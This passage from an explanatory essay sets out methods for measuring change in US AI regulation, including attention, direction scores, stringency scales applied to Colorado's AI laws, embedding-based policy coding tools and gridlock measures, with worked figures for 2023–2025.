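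Some researchers worry that companies could overwhelm regulators with technical information that nobody else can check. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments alone. However, a company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and that may be the information a regulator lacks. Companies can also make their case in private meetings. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, which suggests some division of labor between them.

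About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but businesses weren't reliably more likely to do this than other groups. 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, produced 55% of all self-citations.

The study didn't record what the commenters wanted, and the type of organization is a poor guide to it. In the 2025 consultation on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, while Anthropic asked for more government testing of advanced models and tighter controls on chip exports. A count of industry submissions would miss this difference. Many individuals used that consultation to object to AI companies' training on copyrighted work, but their comments were often too short to be included in Tran and colleagues' sample.

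Even a detailed comment may not change a rule. Love studied 854 federal rules, on all subjects, from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments mainly to protect a rule against later lawsuits. Tran and colleagues cite this study, but they also cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

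## How to combine the measures and test for real change

A government can hold more hearings on AI while removing rules, or pass a strict law that never takes effect. To tell such cases apart, a researcher has to measure attention, direction, adoption and substance separately. The researcher also has to decide beforehand how large a change must be to matter. Political scientists worked on the same problem in fields such as pollution and economic policy long before AI became a political issue.

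### Why attention and policy can move separately

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a cycle that many American public issues go through. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the government can fix it quickly. They gradually learn that a solution would be expensive and would take something away from people who benefit from the present arrangement. Interest fades, often because another issue replaces it. Afterward the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programs that politicians created when interest was highest usually survive.

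AI only partly fits this cycle. ChatGPT's release was a dramatic event, and Congress heard fewer witnesses on AI in 2025 than in 2023. But Downs described issues at the center of public attention, and even in 2026 hardly any Americans named AI as the country's biggest problem. Downs also expected interest to fade when a problem stopped producing exciting events, and AI keeps producing them.

Whether institutions survive matters most for measurement. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) found that government reorganization was busiest during the peak of public concern or just after it. A study that stops when attention peaks may therefore miss much of the policy response. The American and British governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, the year with the most AI witnesses in Congress. Both institutes survived a change of governing party,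 though under new names.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explained why a policy can stay the same for years and then change a great deal. Politicians can't follow every issue, so they leave most to specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups, who tend to keep things as they are. When attention grows, or someone persuades people to see the issue differently, other politicians get involved and the old arrangement can collapse. But a bill still has to pass committees and both chambers, so attention can build for a long time without visibly changing the law. On this view, the lack of a general federal AI law after three years is weak evidence that the hearings achieved nothing.

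Laws can also reassure people without changing much. Edelman (1960), in *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, distinguished an interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols that suggest a threat is under control. Edelman's 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, which Econlib's *a must read* (2010) quotes at length, makes the stronger claim that the most publicized parts of a regulatory law shift the fewest resources. A researcher could test this on AI laws by comparing each provision's stringency with the number of news stories about it.

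Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, thought symbolic policy was most likely when people are anxious about something and can't easily tell whether a law is working. Both conditions hold for AI. Edelman also argued that the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them, so the sincerity of the sponsors of Colorado's 2024 act doesn't settle whether it was symbolic. The act's funding, staffing and enforcement are better evidence.

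One of Edelman's examples shows the risk of judging a law too early. Edelman wrote in 1973 that new laws against air and water pollution reassured people, but that governments often lacked the money or will to enforce them against influential polluters. Yet the Clean Air Act of 1970 went on to reduce American air pollution substantially. Industry opposition can be an early sign that a law is more than symbolic. A commenter on the Econlib post asked why banks would fight a consumer protection agency if it were an empty gesture, and one could ask the same about xAI's suit against Colorado.

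### How deep a change goes

*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) divides a policy into its goals, its instruments and the settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve poverty in old age, the instrument might be a pension and the setting its weekly amount. In a first-order change, the government adjusts only the settings. In a second-order change, it also replaces instruments but keeps its goals. In a third-order change, it also changes how it ranks its goals. Hall's example of a third-order change is Britain's move from Keynesian economics, which used government spending to support employment, to monetarism, which put low inflation first.

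The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties was a first-order change, because a start date is a setting of an existing policy instrument. Colorado's replacement law was at least a second-order change, because it replaced impact assessments with notices and explanations. Trump's January 2025 order is harder to classify. It put American dominance in AI above the safety and civil rights goals in Biden's order, but agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to test high-impact systems. Because the goals changed more than the instruments, the order falls short of a full third-order change in Hall's sense.

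Hall's orders classify changes by kind, not by practical effect. Lowering a computing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²³ operations changes only a setting, but it could bring many more developers under a law. Hall also thought that third-order change worked differently from the others, involving political contests over which experts to trust. But Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, compared budget changes at three levels of detail and found similar statistical patterns, which suggests that one process may produce all three orders.

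Another distinction is between the number of rules and how much they demand. Christoph Knill, Kai Schulze and Jale Tosun call these density and intensity in their study of environmental policy, *Regulatory Policy Outputs and Impacts* (2012). Density gets more attention because it is easier to count. By Stanford HAI's count, the number of AI laws that American states passed in a year tripled between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, Colorado passed the country's broadest AI law and then delayed it, so intensity did not triple as well.

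### A procedure in six steps

Béland and Powell, who study social policy, cite the argument that any analysis of change needs a time frame and categories for judging which changes are significant. The steps below add a few safeguards against confirmation bias.

1. Fix the country, the level of government, the dates and the question. "Did America get tougher on AI?" is too vague. "Did AI developers have more binding federal duties on 31 December 2025 than on 31 December 2022?" has an answer.
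2. Choose one measure each for attention, direction, adoption and substance before looking at the results. Someone who collects ten measures of attention can nearly always find one that rose.
3. Divide counts by a base. For bills, this is the number of AI bills divided by the number of all bills.
4. Code each measure as tightening, loosening or neither, and calculate the direction score.
5. Score stringency by who the rule covers, what it demands, the penalty and whether it is in force.
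6. Write down in advance which results would count as no change.

The base matters because legislatures are busier in some years than in others. If AI bills double from 10 to 20 while all bills double from 1,000 to 2,000, legislators are no more interested in AI than before. For Congress, Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, assembled summaries of more than 80,000 bills introduced since 2012, or roughly 13,000 for each two-year Congress. Stanford HAI counted 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, so their share was about:

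(171 + 221) ÷ 13,000 ≈ 3%

This figure is rough because the denominator is an average over six Congresses. Even with the surge in AI bills, about 97% of what members introduced was about something else.

With T for the number of tightening measures and L for the number of loosening ones, the direction score is:

D = (T − L) ÷ (T + L)

The score runs from −1, if every measure loosens the rules, to +1, if every measure tightens them. It should always appear with the number of measures behind it, because a single tightening law gives the same +1 as a hundred.

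Attention could reasonably be counted as unchanged if it rises or falls by less than 25%, direction if its score is between −0.25 and +0.25, and adoption if it grows by less than 30% between comparable years. The 30% limit reflects the uncertainty in the trackers, whose growth rates for state laws between 2024 and 2025 differed by 30 percentage points. Substance could be counted as unchanged if no new duty is in force that a regulator or court can enforce against AI companies.

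### The United States, 2023–2025

The table applies the procedure to the federal government and the states separately. The witness, rule and law counts come from Stanford HAI, and the bill counts come from MultiState.

| | Federal government | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Witnesses at AI hearings: 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 | AI bills introduced: 634 in 2024, 1,208 in 2025 |
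| Direction | D = +1 for 2023–2024, −0.5 for 2025 | D of at least +0.6 for 2025 |
| Adoption | Rules and orders mentioning AI: 25 in 2023, 59 in 2024, 58 in 2025 | AI laws enacted: 49 in 2023, 150 in 2025 |
| Substance | Reporting duty for the most powerful models under Biden's order; no such duty at the end of 2022 or 2025 | Mostly narrow duties in force by the end of 2025 |

The federal direction score comes from a short list of major measures. For 2023 and 2024, these are Biden's executive order and the two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, all of which tightened the rules. For 2025, the tightening measures are the January rule on chip exports and the Take It Down Act. The loosening ones are the revocation of Biden's order, Trump's order of 23 January, the replacement of the memoranda, the withdrawal of the chip rule, the AI Action Plan, and the December order against state laws:

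(2 − 6) ÷ (2 + 6) = −0.5

Other researchers would make a different list. Biden's officials issued the chip rule days before leaving office, and removing it from the 2025 tightening measures gives a score of −0.71. Leaving out the Action Plan, which only makes recommendations, gives −0.43. Two of the orders issued with the plan are also worth adding. One sped up permits for data centers, and the other required AI models that agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, a new demand on suppliers. Counting the first as loosening and the second as tightening gives −0.4. The score stays negative under each of these choices, though its size changes.

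For the states, MultiState's categories give a lower limit. Of the 144 laws of 2025, 117 restricted deepfakes or put duties on companies or public bodies, and 27 imposed no mandate. Even if all 27 loosened the rules, the score would be:

(117 − 27) ÷ 144 ≈ +0.63

This assumes that none of the 117 loosened the rules overall, though some may have. Deepfake laws account for much of the result. Without them, the lower limit falls to (50 − 27) ÷ 77 ≈ +0.30, so the states' direction was less clear on the questions that matter most to AI companies.

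The substance row depends heavily on the dates chosen. The federal government required reports from developers in 2024 but not at the end of 2022 or 2025, so comparing those two dates would show no change, even though the requirement had been introduced and then removed. A study of state laws that ends on 31 December 2025 would miss California's SB 53 and the Texas AI law, which both took effect the next day. Repeating the analysis with a slightly later end date is an easy way to catch such cases.

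By the limits suggested above, attention and adoption clearly rose at both the federal and state levels, but direction differed, with the federal government loosening regulation and the states tightening it. This isn't a real test, however, because all these figures were public before anyone set the limits. A researcher could run a real test on 2027 by publishing the limits before the new Congress and most state legislatures meet in January.

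#### Why one index would mislead

Some researchers would want to combine the four rows into one number. Suppose each row gets a score from −1 to +1, and a large rise in attention or adoption counts as +1. The federal average for 2025 would be:

(1 − 0.5 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ +0.38

This would count the federal government as favoring more regulation in a year when the president was removing rules. The error comes from treating attention and adoption as if they showed whether a government wants more or less regulation. Trump's orders against regulation raise the count of AI rules, and a hearing on how to block state laws raises the count of witnesses.

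Combining the two levels of government is just as misleading. In 2025 the federal government and the states moved in opposite directions, and their conflict became a policy issue itself. A simple average of their direction scores (−0.5 and +0.63) is close to zero, which suggests that little happened. Reporting four separate figures for each level takes more space but shows the difference.

### Scoring Colorado's two laws

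A stringency score needs written definitions so that two people reading the same law can give it the same score. This scale is one possibility:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Nobody | One product or industry | Important decisions in several industries | Nearly all AI systems |
| Duty | None | Disclose | Disclose, and let people challenge results | Assess the system and prevent harm in advance |
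| Penalty | None | Fine, usually after time to fix the problem | Fine with no guaranteed time to fix it | Fine, plus lawsuits by individuals |
| Date in force | Repealed before it started | Start date still ahead | Started, but not yet enforceable | Enforceable |

Colorado's 2024 act scores 2 for scope, 3 for duty, 2 for penalty and 0 for date. The replacement scores 2, 2, 1 and 1 in early December 2026, a few weeks before it takes effect. Once it is enforceable, its date score will be 3.

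The table shows the weighted averages under three sets of weights, given in the order scope, duty, penalty and date.

| Weights (%) | 2024 act | Replacement, December 2026 | Replacement, once enforceable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 10, 60, 20, 10 | 2.40 | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| 10, 20, 20, 50 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 2.30 |

The ranking doesn't hold. With equal weights the 2024 act comes first now but second once the replacement is enforceable. With 60% of the weight on duty it comes first both times, and with half the weight on the date it comes second both times. Subtracting one law's score from the other's shows why. The 2024 act leads by one point on duty and one on penalty, and trails on date by one point now and three later. It therefore ranks higher only when:

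weight of duty + weight of penalty > points behind on date × weight of date

The weight of scope makes no difference by itself, since the two laws tie on it.

The problem is adding the date to the other three components. This gives the 2024 act up to 2.4 points out of 3, although no company ever had to obey it. It would be better to average scope, duty and penalty into a score for the law on paper, then multiply that score by 1 if the law is enforceable and by 0 if it isn't. With equal weights, the scores on paper are 2.33 for the 2024 act and 1.67 for the replacement. The 2024 act can't rank lower on paper under any weights, because it scores at least as high on every component. After the multiplication, both laws score 0 in December 2026, and only the replacement can ever score above 0.

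These results still depend on the individual scores. The scale treats the step from disclosure to a right of challenge as equal to the step from that right to preventing harm, but a company's lawyer might consider the second step much bigger. The replacement also excludes tools such as spreadsheets, so someone could argue for a lower scope score. At least two people should score each law independently. When Wang and colleagues did this for companies' voluntary commitments, their two scorers agreed on only about three-quarters of simple yes-or-no questions, and a four-point scale leaves more room for disagreement.

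### Using software to code laws

Scoring 150 state laws a year by hand is slow, so researchers have started to automate it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each subject has its own list of weighted topics, with 31 topics across the five lists. In the safety and security list, for example, testing counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

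The software splits a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model turns each passage, and the definition of each topic, into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents meaning. The software then measures how close a passage a is to a topic definition b by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is higher when the two lists of numbers point in more similar directions. For each topic, the software keeps only the policy's best-matching passage. This stops the rest of a long law from outweighing a short but important section, but one stray paragraph can also raise the whole law's score.

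Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts about the tool's design and chose 91 model policies, each an example of one subject. For 73 of the policies (80%), the tool gave its highest score to the expected subject. Always guessing the most common subject would have been right for 28 (31%). But the same policies had helped to shape the topic lists, so the tool would probably be right less often on new texts.

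A second test used 883 documents from AGORA, the policy database at Georgetown University. The tool and two commercial language models put similar numbers of documents under antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. Similar totals are weak validation, because two systems could each put 200 documents in a category without choosing the same ones. AGORA's staff had already tagged the documents by subject, so a full comparison with those tags would have been more informative, but the researchers only spot-checked the tool's answers against them.

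The tool often fails to separate safety from national security. The 20 model policies on safety scored 53.3 on average for safety and 54.7 for national security. Carvão and colleagues attribute this to a real overlap, since both subjects include cybersecurity. That explanation is reasonable, but the overlap makes the tool a poor choice for testing whether governments turned from safety to national security in 2025. Most of the similarity scores also fall between 40 and 65, which the researchers attribute partly to how embeddings work. Commercial models gave more extreme scores. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, two of them gave 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy, while the tool gave 50 and 39. Without agreed correct answers, nobody can tell whether the tool or the commercial models are more accurate.

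The tool's main limitation for studying regulation is that it measures what a text is about, not what it requires. A clause that exempts developers from testing may score as high on testing as one that requires it. The tool also can't detect whether a law is in force. Colorado's 2024 act had the broadest coverage of any document on its own subject, scoring more than 67 points on three of the five civil rights topics.

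A language model that reads whole provisions could code direction instead, but it would need different checks. Researchers could give it pairs of sentences that share a subject but differ in direction, such as "developers must test" and "developers need not test". A model that codes both the same way is detecting only the subject. They should also code a random sample by hand. If the model is right on 90% of 200 provisions, the margin of error for its accuracy is about 4 points.

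Even random mistakes bias the direction score. If the model confuses tightening and loosening at the same rate e in both directions, then on average:

measured D = (1 − 2e) × true D

With 10% errors, a true score of −0.5 would appear as −0.4. A less accurate model makes every government look more neutral than it is. A researcher who knows the error rate, e, can correct for this by dividing the measured score by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 in this example.

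Software is already useful for the simpler job of finding copied text. Carvão and colleagues describe a project by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University that traced shared language across 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions. Grouping near-identical bills would show how many separate proposals legislators are considering, which a raw count of bills overstates.

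### Laws passed compared with issues raised

Counts of laws also don't show how much a legislature left undone. The political scientist Sarah Binder addressed this in 1999 with a measure of gridlock:

gridlock = issues on the agenda without a new law ÷ all issues on the agenda

Binder's team identified the agenda by reading more than 15,000 unsigned *New York Times* editorials from 1947 to 1996, then checked whether Congress had passed a law on each issue the editorials raised.

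Loffredo and Yun automated a version of this for 2013 to 2024. Their software searches *New York Times* articles for major issues, finds related bills and checks whether any became law. For the Congress of 2019–2020, four of the ten issues it listed had no related law, so gridlock was 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. The researchers still had to review the bills by hand, because the software didn't always filter out unrelated ones.

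The result depends on what counts as an issue. One of the ten was the impeachment of the president, which Congress doesn't settle by passing a law. Without it, gridlock falls to 3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.33. The result also depends on what counts as addressing an issue, because any related law is enough, however small. "Tech regulation and privacy" counted as addressed in that Congress, although the United States still had no general privacy law.

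Both problems would affect a gridlock score for AI. Suppose a researcher lists five AI issues that Congress faced in 2025: sexual deepfakes, the safety of advanced models, discrimination, children's use of chatbots, and preemption of state laws. Congress passed a law on only the first, the Take It Down Act, so gridlock would be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. If the researcher listed "AI regulation" as a single issue instead, the same law would reduce gridlock to zero. To avoid this, a researcher could define the issues narrowly and count an issue as addressed only if the new law reaches a minimum stringency score.

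Preemption needs separate treatment even then. Gridlock counts the absence of a law as a failure to act, but most senators probably considered removing the moratorium a success.
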